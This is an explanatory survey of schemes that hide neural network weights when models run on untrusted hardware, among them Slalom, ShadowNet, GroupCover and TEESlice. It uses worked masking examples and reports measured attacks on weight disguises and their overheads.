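# Protecting neural network weights by masking intermediate activations: the main schemes and their limits

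## Background: sending a layer's arithmetic to an untrusted processor

A trained neural network consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies increasingly run their models on machines they don't own, such as rented cloud servers, phones and computers in a customer's data centre. Activation masking is a family of techniques for running a model on such machines without revealing its weights. A small area of the machine, isolated by the hardware, stores the secrets. The ordinary processor outside this area does the large multiplications, and secret random numbers disguise the data that passes between the two. The technique goes back to Slalom, a 2018 system that protected the user's data but left the weights exposed, and adapting it to protect the weights requires other measures in addition to masking.

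### Why weights are worth stealing, and what the host sees

Weights are unusually easy to steal because they are a single digital artifact, whereas a laboratory's know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's heads (RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). They are also expensive to make. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids both the final training run and the experiments that led up to it, though the weights alone don't show how to make the next model. Smaller companies also have something to lose, since many fine-tune a freely available model (train it further) on data that nobody else has.

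Most discussion of weight theft is about break-ins at the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the chief executive of the security company Irregular wrote with RAND, lists 38 distinct routes of attack and defines five levels of security against them. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which is enough to protect against criminals but not governments.

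The host, meaning the machine that runs a model and whoever controls it, receives the model by agreement and so does not need to break in to get it. Google, for instance, offers its Gemini models inside customers' own data centres, according to Google Cloud, and app makers ship smaller models to millions of phones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, that a phone's owner can extract such a model by reverse-engineering the app or copying the device's memory. Encrypting the file protects the model only until it runs, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights to do its multiplications.

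*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that during ordinary inference (the running of a trained model) on a server, the prompt, the generated text and the weights are all unencrypted in memory and on the links between chips. The operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and a technician with physical access can all read them there. Researchers who design protections usually assume that all of these are hostile. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), the adversary controls everything outside the sealed area and can read or alter every message that crosses its boundary. The adversary also knows the model's architecture and the details of the protection scheme, but not the secrets inside the sealed area.

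### Running the whole model inside the sealed area

That sealed area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware encrypts or isolates the TEE's memory and can sign a statement of what code is running inside, so a remote company can check the code before sending any secrets. Intel's SGX protects a single process, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect an entire virtual machine, and ARM's TrustZone, common on phones, sets up a separate system alongside the normal one. Researchers have published attacks on TEEs, but the masking literature assumes the TEE is secure.

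The most obvious approach, running the whole model in the TEE, was very slow in 2018. The SGX chips that Tramèr and Boneh (2018) used for *Slalom* gave protected programs 128 MB of memory. VGG16, a standard image-recognition network of the time, needs about 500 MB, so the chip had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. Running several threads at once didn't noticeably help. The TEE was also on a desktop CPU, while the unprotected alternative was a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh report that the GPU was at least 50 times faster. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) give the same factor of 50 as the worst-case slowdown from shielding a whole model.

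That number no longer applies to data centres. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 language models entirely inside current Intel TEEs and lost under 10% of throughput compared with the same CPU without a TEE. GPUs remain much faster, however, and the bigger change is that Nvidia now builds a TEE into its high-end GPUs. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5–20.2% when many requests arrive together. For the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, report a loss of 1–3% on a well-configured system and 30–40% on stock software.

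A company that can insist on such a GPU has much less reason to use masks, but many hosts don't have one. Consumer cards such as the GeForce RTX 4090 contain no TEE, and in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for the 4090, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *TEESlice*. Saini and colleagues report that TrustZone on a phone typically offers 16 to 64 MB of protected memory, which is far too little for a language model. The H100's protection also leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted, as Chrapek and colleagues note. So the situation that Slalom addressed, a slow trusted chip next to a fast untrusted one, is still common outside the best-equipped data centres.

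### Which steps can go outside

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called the activation, and passes a new list to the next layer. A layer usually applies a linear step and then a nonlinear one, and what the trusted execution environment (TEE) can send to the untrusted processor depends on the difference between these steps.

In the linear step every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Write the inputs as a column x and the weights as a grid W with one row per output. Output number i is then

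y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_im·x_m

and the whole step is the matrix multiplication y = Wx. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, look different on paper, but one can rewrite them as matrix multiplications too. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition:

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

Adding r to the input x shifts the output by exactly Wr, whatever x is. Anyone who knows Wr can subtract it to recover the original output.

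Nonlinear steps don't have this property. The most common example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the mask is r = 5. If the input is −3, the TEE sends 2 and the untrusted processor returns 2. The correct answer is 0, so the TEE would have to subtract 2. If the input is −4, the TEE sends 1, gets back 1, and would have to subtract 1. The correction therefore depends on the input x as well as r, and to compute it from x the TEE would have to do the ReLU itself.

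The nonlinear steps take little computation. Tramèr and Boneh measured them at about 1.5% of the total for VGG16 on a single CPU thread. The TEE can therefore run them itself and send only the matrix multiplications outside.

### Mask, compute, unmask

Slalom uses this approach for cloud services, where a user might want a private photograph classified without the service seeing it. The server contains a TEE and a GPU. For each linear layer, the TEE adds a secret mask r to the activation x and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by W. The TEE then subtracts the correction term Wr from the result to get Wx.

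In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 11 (so 38 becomes 5, and −3 becomes 8). The weight matrix W has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), the activation is x = (1, 2), and the TEE has drawn the mask r = (9, 4). The TEE has also computed the correction term Wr in advance. It equals (2·9 + 3·4, 1·9 + 4·4) = (30, 25), which is (8, 3) modulo 11.

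| Step | Where | Calculation | Result modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | TEE | (1, 2) + (9, 4) | (10, 6) |
| Compute | GPU | (2·10 + 3·6, 1·10 + 4·6) = (38, 34) | (5, 1) |
| Unmask | TEE | (5, 1) − (8, 3) = (−3, −2) | (8, 9) |

Multiplying W by the original x gives (2·1 + 3·2, 1·1 + 4·2) = (8, 9), the same answer. The GPU handled only (10, 6) and (5, 1).

The TEE then applies the nonlinear step to (8, 9), adds a new mask and sends the result to the GPU for the next layer, repeating this until the end of the network. Slalom also checks that the GPU has multiplied correctly, using a randomised test that takes little compute. For VGG16, the TEE and GPU exchange more than 50 MB per image, which is tolerable between two chips in one machine but impractical over the internet.

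On VGG16, Tramèr and Boneh's system classified images 13 times as fast with masking alone as when everything ran in SGX, and 10.7 times as fast with the correctness test added. The speedups were smaller on a variant of MobileNet, a network slimmed down for phones, at 5.0 and 4.1 times, because it has less multiplication to send to the untrusted processor.

### Why the masked activation reveals nothing

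In the example, the host sees (10, 6). If the mask was (9, 4), x was (1, 2), but an equally likely mask, (5, 1), would mean x was (5, 5). There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible activations, and for each of them exactly one mask produces (10, 6). Because the TEE drew its mask uniformly, meaning every mask had the same chance, seeing (10, 6) gives the host no evidence for any one activation over another.

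In general, for an activation of m numbers modulo a prime p, and for every x and every z,

Pr[x + r = z] = 1/p^m

The right-hand side does not contain x, so z gives the host no new information about x, however much computing power the host has. Cryptographers call this construction the one-time pad.

Each mask must be uniformly random and used only once. If the TEE uses the same r for two activations x and x′, the host can subtract one message from the other, which cancels the mask and reveals x − x′. Slalom relaxes the randomness requirement slightly in practice. It generates its masks with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of numbers that look random, so its privacy theorem assumes that the host cannot tell the stream from true randomness. This assumption is standard in cryptography, and the problems with later schemes do not come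 from it.

Modular arithmetic lets the TEE draw masks uniformly from all possible values. This is impossible with the decimal fractions that networks normally use, because they have no largest or smallest value. The TEE has to pick masks from a limited range instead, and the edges of that range can leak information. If the masks lie between −100 and 100 and the host sees a masked value of 103, it learns that x was at least 3. Wider masks make such leaks rarer but never rule them out, and they also make it harder to recover small values accurately with the computer's limited precision. The integers modulo 11 have no edges, because 10 + 1 is 0. The integers modulo any prime form a finite field, and *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Slalom, notes that perfect masking needs a finite set of this kind.

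So the TEE must first turn activations and weights into integers. Slalom multiplies each number by 2^8 = 256 and rounds, which turns 0.7 into 179. The product of an activation and a weight is then scaled by 256 × 256, so the TEE divides by 256 and rounds again. The prime must be larger than any value the real computation produces. If the example had used 7 instead of 11, the true output 8 would have come back as 1, and the TEE could not have told the two apart. Tramèr and Boneh chose p = 2^24 − 3 and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the networks they tested.

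The conversion slows computation and increases memory use. In Slalom, modular arithmetic forces the GPU to use double-precision numbers, which are slower to process. Saini and colleagues point out that one large weight matrix of LLaMA-3 8B grows from 112 MB in its usual 16-bit format to 224 MB as 32-bit integers.

### The price of the correction term

The problem with these three steps is that the TEE needs Wr to unmask the result. The mask is as long as the activation, so computing Wr takes as many multiplications as the product that the TEE offloaded. Each product takes four multiplications in the 2-by-2 example and nearly 59 million for the LLaMA matrix just mentioned, which has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

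The TEE also cannot have the GPU compute Wr, because it would have to send r in the clear, and the host could then recover the activation by subtracting r from the masked version. Hiding r under a second mask only creates a second correction term.

In Slalom, the TEE can draw masks and compute correction terms before any input arrives, when demand is low, because the masks don't depend on the user's input. The TEE keeps the seed for regenerating the masks and stores the correction terms, encrypted, in the host's ordinary memory or on disk. When a photograph comes in, the TEE only has to do the additions, subtractions, nonlinear steps and correctness test.

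Bruhns and colleagues point out that preparation and the live phase together take longer than running the whole network inside the TEE. The operator also has to predict how many inputs will arrive, because performance collapses once the prepared masks run out. The GPU sits idle during preparation. They also found that Slalom's prototype computes the correction terms outside the TEE, which a comment in the code calls "obviously insecure". The speed-ups of 13 and 5 times therefore apply only to the live phase. Slalom shortens the wait for an answer but increases the total work, so it suits a service with bursts of traffic and long lulls between them, but not a server that is busy all day.

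Carnival uses the GPU in the preparation phase. The host multiplies W by a set of public random vectors. The TEE secretly picks some of those vectors and adds them to make a mask, then adds the matching products to get the correction term, so it never multiplies by W. Security depends on the difficulty of the subset sum problem, which is to work out which numbers from a known list add up to a given total. With cautious settings, the preparation ran 2.2 to 11 times as fast.

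Language models add to this pressure because they repeat the whole pass through the network for each token (a word or piece of a word) they generate. Saini and colleagues found that computing a fresh correction term took the TEE over 70 milliseconds per layer on LLaMA-3 8B. Designers have looked hard for a method that needs less computation.

### What Slalom does not hide

The steps described so far protect x but not W. The GPU needs W in plain form to multiply by it, and holds it for as long as the service runs. Tramèr and Boneh state that Slalom "does not try to hide the model weights from the untrusted processor". The cloud service they had in mind did not need this protection, because the company that owned the server also owned the model. Zhang and colleagues later correctly listed Slalom among systems that cannot stop model theft, although it was not designed to do so.

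When the model's owner and the machine's owner are different parties, masks alone do not protect the weights, because a host that has W can copy it. A scheme for protecting weights therefore has to change what the host receives. It can split W and keep one part in the TEE, as SLIP does. It can transform W, for example with a secret shuffle and rescaling, as ShadowNet does. It can also withhold the valuable weights and give the host only weights that are already public, as TEESlice does. The correction term then becomes the mask multiplied by whatever matrix the host holds.

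In these schemes, the masks now serve to stop the host from working out the weights from a layer's inputs and outputs. A linear layer is a set of linear equations, so a host that sees enough different inputs and their matching outputs can solve for the weights. If part of W stays in the TEE but the activations entering and leaving it are sent unmasked, the host can eventually reconstruct that part.

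But the proof of secrecy for x does not carry over to W. The one-time pad works because each mask is used only once, on one activation. A transformed weight matrix, by contrast, stays unchanged on the host's disk, where the host can study it for months and compare it with anything else it can find. Each transformation therefore needs its own security argument, and these arguments have mostly been much weaker than the ones for the masks.

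### Two baselines for judging a scheme

However well a model's weights are hidden, an attacker can collect its outputs and train a copy on them, called a surrogate model. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a scheme leaks beyond those outputs, and Zhang and colleagues define the two ends of the scale for measuring this.

The black-box baseline, at one end of the range, is how good a surrogate the attacker can build without using any exposed weights or activations. Zhang and colleagues measure it by assuming that the entire model runs in the TEE and outputs only the final label ("cat", with no confidence score). The white-box baseline, at the other end, is how good a surrogate the attacker can build when all the weights are exposed. Their attacker starts from a public pretrained model and can only make a number of queries to the victim equal to less than 1% of the number of examples in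 the victim's training data. Under these conditions, the white-box surrogates were 4.24 times as accurate as the black-box ones. Li and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.57 in an extended version of the same study with more experiments.

Hiding weights can at best reduce an attacker's success to the black-box baseline. A scheme that leaves it near the white-box baseline slows the model for its users and adds very little protection.

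Some researchers doubt that protecting the weights is worth the trouble. Bruhns and colleagues do not consider model privacy, on the grounds that strong attacks can already extract a model from its answers alone. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that stealing a model this way usually takes tens of thousands of queries and gives a poor copy, while exposed weights give a good copy with almost no queries. On the image classifiers they tested, with few queries allowed, the gap between the two attacks was more than fourfold, which seems large enough to make protection well worthwhile.

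However, the gap would change if the attacker could make more queries or the model returned more information, because either would raise the black-box baseline. Zhang and colleagues justify the label-only rule with a survey of 24 popular Android apps, all of which showed users only a label. A chatbot returns whole paragraphs, each of which is presumably more useful for training a surrogate than a single label.

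## ShadowNet and GroupCover: transforming the weights as well as masking the inputs

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) designed *ShadowNet* for phone apps. It keeps Slalom's masks and also disguises the weights, which Slalom had left exposed. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that 41% of the models in the apps they surveyed were stored unencrypted in the app package, where anyone who downloaded the app could copy them. The phone's TEE had too little memory to run a whole model. The development board used for ShadowNet left 14 MB of protected memory for programs in the TEE, and AlexNet, one of the image classifiers ShadowNet was meant to protect, takes up 242 MB.

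### Disguising the filters

ShadowNet is designed for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time. Each filter in a convolutional layer slides over the input, produces one output channel, and acts like one row of the weight matrix W. Here w_i is filter i, and w_i·x is its output on the activation x.

The basic idea is to multiply each filter by a secret random number λ_i and add a random filter f_i of the same shape:

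ŵ_i = λ_i w_i + f_i

The host receives ŵ_i and never w_i. Because the layer is linear, the host's output is λ_i(w_i·x) + f_i·x, and the TEE can get back to the true output:

w_i·x = (ŵ_i·x − f_i·x) / λ_i

The term f_i·x depends on the activation, unlike Slalom's correction terms, so the TEE cannot compute it in advance. If every filter had its own f_i, the TEE would have to do as many multiplications as it had sent outside. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* about any weight matrix masked with a full matrix of independent random numbers. This masking protects the weights well but leaves no reason to use the GPU.

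Sun and colleagues avoid this by having the host compute f·x as well. They draw a small number of random filters, use each to cover several real filters, and shuffle the random filters in with the disguised ones. In their example, a layer with 64 filters becomes one with 76, 12 of them random. The host applies all 76 without knowing which are random. The TEE keeps the shuffle order, the scaling numbers and a record of which random filter covers which real one, so it can pick out the outputs it needs.

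The masks on the activations work as in Slalom, with a fresh mask m for every convolutional layer and every run. For a filter covered by the random filter f, the whole calculation is

w_i·x = [ŵ_i·(x + m) − f·(x + m)] / λ_i − w_i·m

This example uses the same numbers as the Slalom example, but in ordinary arithmetic. The filters are (2, 3) and (1, 4), the activation is (1, 2) and the mask is (9, 4), which gives the correction terms (30, 25). Scaling the filters by 3 and 2 and adding the same random filter, (4, 1), to each gives (10, 10) and (6, 9). The host holds these two filters and (4, 1), in an order that only the TEE knows.

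| Step | Where | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | TEE | (1, 2) + (9, 4) | (10, 6) |
| Compute | Host | (10·10 + 10·6, 6·10 + 9·6, 4·10 + 1·6) | (160, 114, 46) |
| Remove the random filter | TEE | (160 − 46, 114 − 46) | (114, 68) |
| Undo the scaling | TEE | (114 / 3, 68 / 2) | (38, 34) |
| Unmask | TEE | (38, 34) − (30, 25) | (8, 9) |

The result is again (8, 9), the true output.

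In ShadowNet, Sun and colleagues use ordinary arithmetic and draw all their random numbers from a wide interval of decimal fractions rather than from a finite field. Even the masks on the activations therefore fall slightly short of a perfect one-time pad because, as explained earlier, a masked value near either end of its possible range reveals something about the activation.

MobileNet, another of their test networks, also contains depthwise layers, in which each filter reads only one channel of the input. Sun and colleagues add no random filter to these layers. They multiply each filter by its λ, and the TEE divides the matching input channel by the same number. The two cancel, so the TEE only has to reverse the shuffle. The host's copy of a depthwise filter is therefore an exact multiple of the original.

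### What stays unmasked, and the slowdown

The input to the first layer and the output of the last layer cross the boundary unmasked. The phone's owner supplies the photograph and reads the answer, so masking them would hide nothing. The TEE masks every activation in between.

Sun and colleagues tested four image classifiers on a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor. The table compares each one with its unprotected version on the same CPU.

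| Network | Added time per image | Increase | Effect of moving ShadowNet's outside work to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNets | 284 ms | 183% | 38 ms faster |
| ResNet-44 | 51 ms | 221% | 9 ms slower |
| MiniVGG | 48 ms | 178% | 10 ms faster |
| AlexNet | 137 ms | 61% | 32 ms faster |

Loading the masks into the TEE causes much of the delay. MobileNets needs 37 MB of masks per image, and loading them takes about 200 of the 284 extra milliseconds. AlexNet is by far the largest of the four models but slows down least because it needs less than 5 MB of masks. ResNet-44 has small masks but many layers, so the phone loses time switching into and out of the TEE 44 times per image. These timings exclude the time spent computing the correction terms, which the TEE does beforehand, as in Slalom.

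Using the GPU barely improved speed because it was only about twice as fast as the CPU on this board, and starting a new GPU job for every layer used up most of the gain.

ShadowNet looks better on a machine with a stronger GPU. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested it on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using a desktop computer with an SGX processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, took 23.3 seconds per input entirely inside the TEE, 6.0 seconds with ShadowNet and 4.3 seconds with Slalom. Across the models they timed, disguising the weights added 34% to 39% to Slalom's running time, which seems a modest overhead if the disguise works.

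### The argument that the disguise works

Sun and colleagues aimed to ensure that an attacker would learn nothing beyond what the model's answers reveal, apart from some facts about its architecture, but they proved a weaker result. They defined a disguised layer's feasible set as all the original layers that could have produced it under some choice of the secrets, and proved that each of these is equally likely to be the real one, given everything the host sees. They also conjectured that stealing a model from ShadowNet takes about as many queries as stealing it through its answers alone.

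The theorem holds only if the attacker starts with no idea which weights are plausible, because otherwise the members of the feasible set could not all be equally likely. Real attackers have some idea, since trained weights follow recognisable statistical patterns and a model fine-tuned from a public checkpoint stays close to it. They may be able to rule out most of the feasible set, however large it is. So the theorem does not support the conjecture against the attackers that model owners face.

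Sun and colleagues also tested an attack on a small network with four convolutional layers. They copied the disguised filters into a new network, froze them and trained everything else. The new network learned more slowly than the original and did worse than a network with random frozen filters. They concluded that the disguised weights "contain no useful information about the original weights".

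That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment tested an attacker who uses the disguised weights as they are. It gives little evidence about one who first tries to remove the disguise. Wang and colleagues got a similar result on transformers: surrogates that started from ShadowNet's disguised weights were on average only 0.65 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. But they also found that comparing the same weights with a public checkpoint undid most of the protection.

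### The host holds the random filters

Zhou and colleagues criticise ShadowNet for the shortcut that makes it fast. The TEE does not keep all the information about the cover on the weights to itself, they write, because part of it goes to the GPU so that the GPU can do the work, and this gives an attacker something extra to use. (They call the cover a mask. They mean the random filters added to the weights. The masks on the activations stay in the TEE.)

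In the 64-filter example, the host's memory holds all 12 random filters, mixed in with the 64 filters they cover. Only the shuffle, the scaling numbers and the record of which filter covers which are secret. Each random filter also covers more than five real ones on average, whereas the TEE uses each fresh mask only once.

Sun and colleagues found that the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the total number of filters. They argue that adding random filters also improves security, because it enlarges the feasible set. But the host would still hold every random filter, even if the designer doubled the layer by adding one for every real filter.

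Zhou and colleagues make this observation about the design but did not test their attack on ShadowNet. *Amulet* (2025), which proposes a competing scheme, makes the related criticism that attackers can learn about the model from the statistical distribution of ShadowNet's disguised weights.

### Too little randomness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GroupCover* that such weaknesses were general. They found that existing TEE-based schemes for disguising weights shared a flaw, which they called the "fragility of randomness", that an attacker could exploit to recover about 97% of the secret model.

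A newspaper cryptogram has the same flaw. It replaces each letter with another, which allows about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but people can still solve it because the substitution preserves the pattern of letter frequencies. The number of possible secrets matters less than whether they hide the patterns in the original. Soter, a scheme from 2022, is an extreme case. According to Wang and colleagues, it multiplies the weights it sends outside by a secret number that changes periodically. A 768 by 768 matrix has nearly 590,000 weights, and a single unknown number does very little to disguise them.

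Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), who based the attack set-up in *MirageNet* on GroupCover's, say the test used different patterns depending on how much of the model a scheme changes.

Some schemes replace only the most important weights and keep the true values in the TEE. NNSplitter, Zheng and colleagues' main example, changes about 0.002% of a model's weights. The weights of a trained layer form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the replaced weights show up as clumps that break it. An attacker who can identify the replaced weights already has all the others and only needs to retrain the replaced ones.

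Other schemes, including Soter, change every weight. For these, the test used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Private weights remain very similar to those of the public model they came from, and multiplying a list by a positive number does not change its direction. The similarity therefore remains after scaling, and the attacker can use it to reverse simple transformations. In both cases, the attacker finishes by training the recovered model on the victim model's outputs.

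Zheng and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on Soter, ShadowNet and Magnitude (a scheme that replaces the largest weights). They used four image classifiers and assumed an attacker who knows the protection scheme, has the matching public model and holds up to 10% of the original training data. With no protection, the attacker's surrogate models were 2.60 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. Magnitude reduced this ratio only to 2.44, Soter to 2.25 and ShadowNet to 1.95. ShadowNet did best, closing about 40% of the gap between no protection and the black-box baseline.

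These figures may be unreliable, because Zheng and colleagues were promoting their own scheme, ConvShatter, and their abstract still contains a drafting note to fill in a number. The ranking is still plausible, since ShadowNet scales the weights and adds random filters, while Soter only scales the weights.

### Covering filters with each other

GroupCover's own defence mixes the real filters together. It divides a layer's filters into groups and replaces each filter with a weighted sum of all the filters in its group, using secret weightings. Then it shuffles the results. If W_j is the matrix whose rows are the filters in group j, and A_j is a secret square matrix that has an inverse, the host receives

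Ŵ_j = A_j W_j

and the TEE recovers the group's outputs by applying the inverse:

W_j x = A_j⁻¹ (Ŵ_j x)

If the secret combinations of the earlier filters (2, 3) and (1, 4) are "the first plus twice the second" and "the first plus the second", the host receives (4, 11) and (3, 7). It returns 106 and 72 for the masked activation (10, 6). The TEE subtracts 72 from 106 to get 34, the second filter's output, then subtracts 34 from 72 to get 38, the first filter's output. Both match the values in the earlier table, and the TEE removes the mask as before.

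Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this mutual covering. It needs no separate random filters, so the host has none to study. It also changes the filters' directions. In the example, (4, 11) is not a multiple of either original filter, so comparing it with a public model one filter at a time is much less informative. GroupCover's designers report that it brings an attacker down to about the black-box baseline and protects more than three times as well as earlier schemes. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, surrogates built against GroupCover reached 1.14 times the black-box baseline, meaning that GroupCover closed about 90% of the gap. A summary table in the same paper rates GroupCover's security as "low", but the measurement is better evidence than that rating.

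GroupCover leaves more work for the TEE than ShadowNet does. The TEE can undo ShadowNet's disguise with one subtraction and one division per output number, but GroupCover's takes one multiplication per output number for every filter in the group. If a layer has 768 filters in eight groups, each group has 96 filters, so the TEE does 96 multiplications per output instead of the 768 needed for the full product. If the number of groups stays the same, the TEE's share of the multiplications stays at one eighth however large the model becomes, whereas with ShadowNet its share shrinks as layers get wider. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their attack tests because they judged that it needs too much computation to count as a lightweight scheme, so its absence from the list of schemes they broke doesn't show that it resists their attacks.

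Measurements of GroupCover's overhead differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 19% compared with an unprotected model. Zheng and colleagues found that GroupCover cut AlexNet's throughput by about 44%, from roughly 8,000 images per second to 4,500, compared with a plain pipeline that already used both a TEE and a GPU. The second slowdown would be expected to be smaller, because its baseline should already be slower than an unprotected model. Differences in hardware or in the quality of each team's implementation may explain the discrepancy. Neither figure comes from a language model, where the wider layers would give the TEE more work.

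### How GroupCover picks its groups

GroupCover treats filters as vectors and groups them by the distance between them rather than at random. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness because an attacker who has the public checkpoint, which the fine-tuned weights resemble, may be able to guess which filters GroupCover mixed together.

If Zhou and colleagues are right, the grouping adds little secrecy, because it follows from weights that the attacker roughly knows. That would weaken GroupCover's claim to sufficient randomness, but it would not break the scheme by itself, because the attacker would still have to find the secret weightings within each group. Zhou and colleagues did not try their attack on GroupCover and say only that the public weights "may help". The TEE could undo random groups of the same size with no more work, so this weakness looks easy to fix, although nobody appears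 to have measured how well GroupCover protects a model with random groups.

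## TEESlice: giving the host only public weights

ShadowNet and GroupCover send every linear layer to the host disguised. A simpler approach keeps a few layers in the TEE and leaves the rest on the host undisguised. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found that it gave very little protection. Their alternative, TEESlice, gives the host only weights that are already public and trains everything private into small add-ons that never leave the TEE.

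### Hiding some layers and exposing the rest

DarkneTZ, a 2020 scheme for phones and similar devices, keeps a network's last layers in the TEE. Its designers mainly wanted to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data, and they thought that only the last layers revealed this. Serdab, from the same year, keeps the first layers in the TEE instead. Li and colleagues note that it was designed to hide a user's input from a cloud server, so it would be unsurprising if it protected weights badly.

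These schemes don't mask the activations passed between the TEE and the host. In Serdab, for example, the TEE sends an activation to the host, which runs all the remaining layers. Masking would not work there because those layers include nonlinear steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, Soter and ShadowNet on AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each trained on four image datasets, which makes 12 tests. Li and colleagues added two larger networks, for 20 tests in all. In both studies, the attacker knew the model's architecture, had the matching public checkpoint and could make only a few queries (fewer than 500 for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes). To build the surrogate, the attacker copied that checkpoint, swapped in the victim model's exposed weights and trained the result on the victim model's outputs.

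The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

| Scheme | What the TEE holds | 12 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear steps and the secrets of the disguise | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 3.85 |
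| Soter | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 4.20 |

None of the schemes is close to 1. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, an attacker with only the model's answers built a surrogate that was 20% accurate. Surrogates reached 88% against DarkneTZ and 94% against Serdab, while the stolen model scored 96%.

The averages for ShadowNet look slightly too high. Its individual results average about 3.98 over the 12 tests and 4.39 over the 20, which would put it close to Serdab and DarkneTZ. Even so, ShadowNet closed less than 10% of the gap between no protection and the black-box baseline, whereas Zheng and colleagues later measured about 40%. The two teams' results for Magnitude roughly agree, so the difference probably comes from how well each attack undid ShadowNet's disguise. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights using the public model.

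Hiding a few layers fails because the attacker already has good substitutes for them. Fine-tuning usually leaves a layer close to its public version, so the attacker can copy the exposed layers exactly, use public versions of the hidden ones, and repair the resulting network with a few hundred of the victim model's outputs.

Hiding more layers in the TEE can reduce the surrogate to the black-box level, but usually only if the TEE does nearly all of the network's arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues found that the TEE had to do 82% of it on average when they hid layers from the end of the network, and 95% when they hid them from the start. The amount also varied unpredictably. AlexNet needed 100% on CIFAR10 but only 39% on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. An owner would therefore have to run the attack on each new model to find a safe setting.

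### Partition before training

Zhang and colleagues say the problem is that owners usually fine-tune the whole model on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, every layer contains something learned from that data. In TEESlice, the owner instead divides the model into a public part and a private part first, then trains only the private part. The researchers call this "partition before training".

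An earlier scheme, eNNclave, also put public layers on the GPU but kept only the end of the network private. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this cut accuracy by 34% on average, presumably because one private layer can't make up for general-purpose features in all the layers before it.

In TEESlice, the host runs an unmodified public pretrained model, called the backbone. The private part is a set of small layers, called slices, spread through the network. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a result into another layer nearby. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.

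Training begins with far more slices than the TEE can run. Each slice's output is multiplied by a number learned during training, and a slice whose number is close to zero contributes little. The owner removes the least important slices, retrains the rest and repeats this for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. Zhang and colleagues gave half the usual training time to the initial training and half to this repeated removal and retraining, so the whole process took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

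The TEE runs the finished slices and the backbone's nonlinear steps. The weights on the host are identical to a public checkpoint that anyone can download, so an attacker learns nothing about the private data by comparing the two.

This argument holds only if the backbone is public. MirrorNet, a 2023 scheme, also pairs a backbone on the host with a small companion network in the TEE, according to the 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. But Li and colleagues list it among the schemes whose backbone leaks some private information.

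### What the masks protect

TEESlice still needs masks because data passes constantly between the public backbone and the private slices. Without masks, the host could solve for the weights of a linear slice. Li and colleagues add that even if the hidden part has several layers, some nonlinear, the host can train a copy using its inputs and outputs, which are much more informative than the model's final answers.

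The masks work as they do in Slalom. In the earlier example, suppose W is a public backbone layer and a slice adds (3, −6) to its output when the activation is (1, 2). The host receives the masked activation (10, 6) and returns (5, 1). The TEE unmasks this to (8, 9), adds the slice's output to get (11, 3), applies the nonlinear step and masks the result for the next layer. The host knows W, but it doesn't see the activation (1, 2) or the sum (11, 3), so it can't isolate what the slice added.

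Zhang and colleagues round each activation to an 8-bit integer and add a fresh mask modulo a large prime p. They say the method works for any p above 2^8, but p must also exceed the range of the layer's outputs, as in Slalom.

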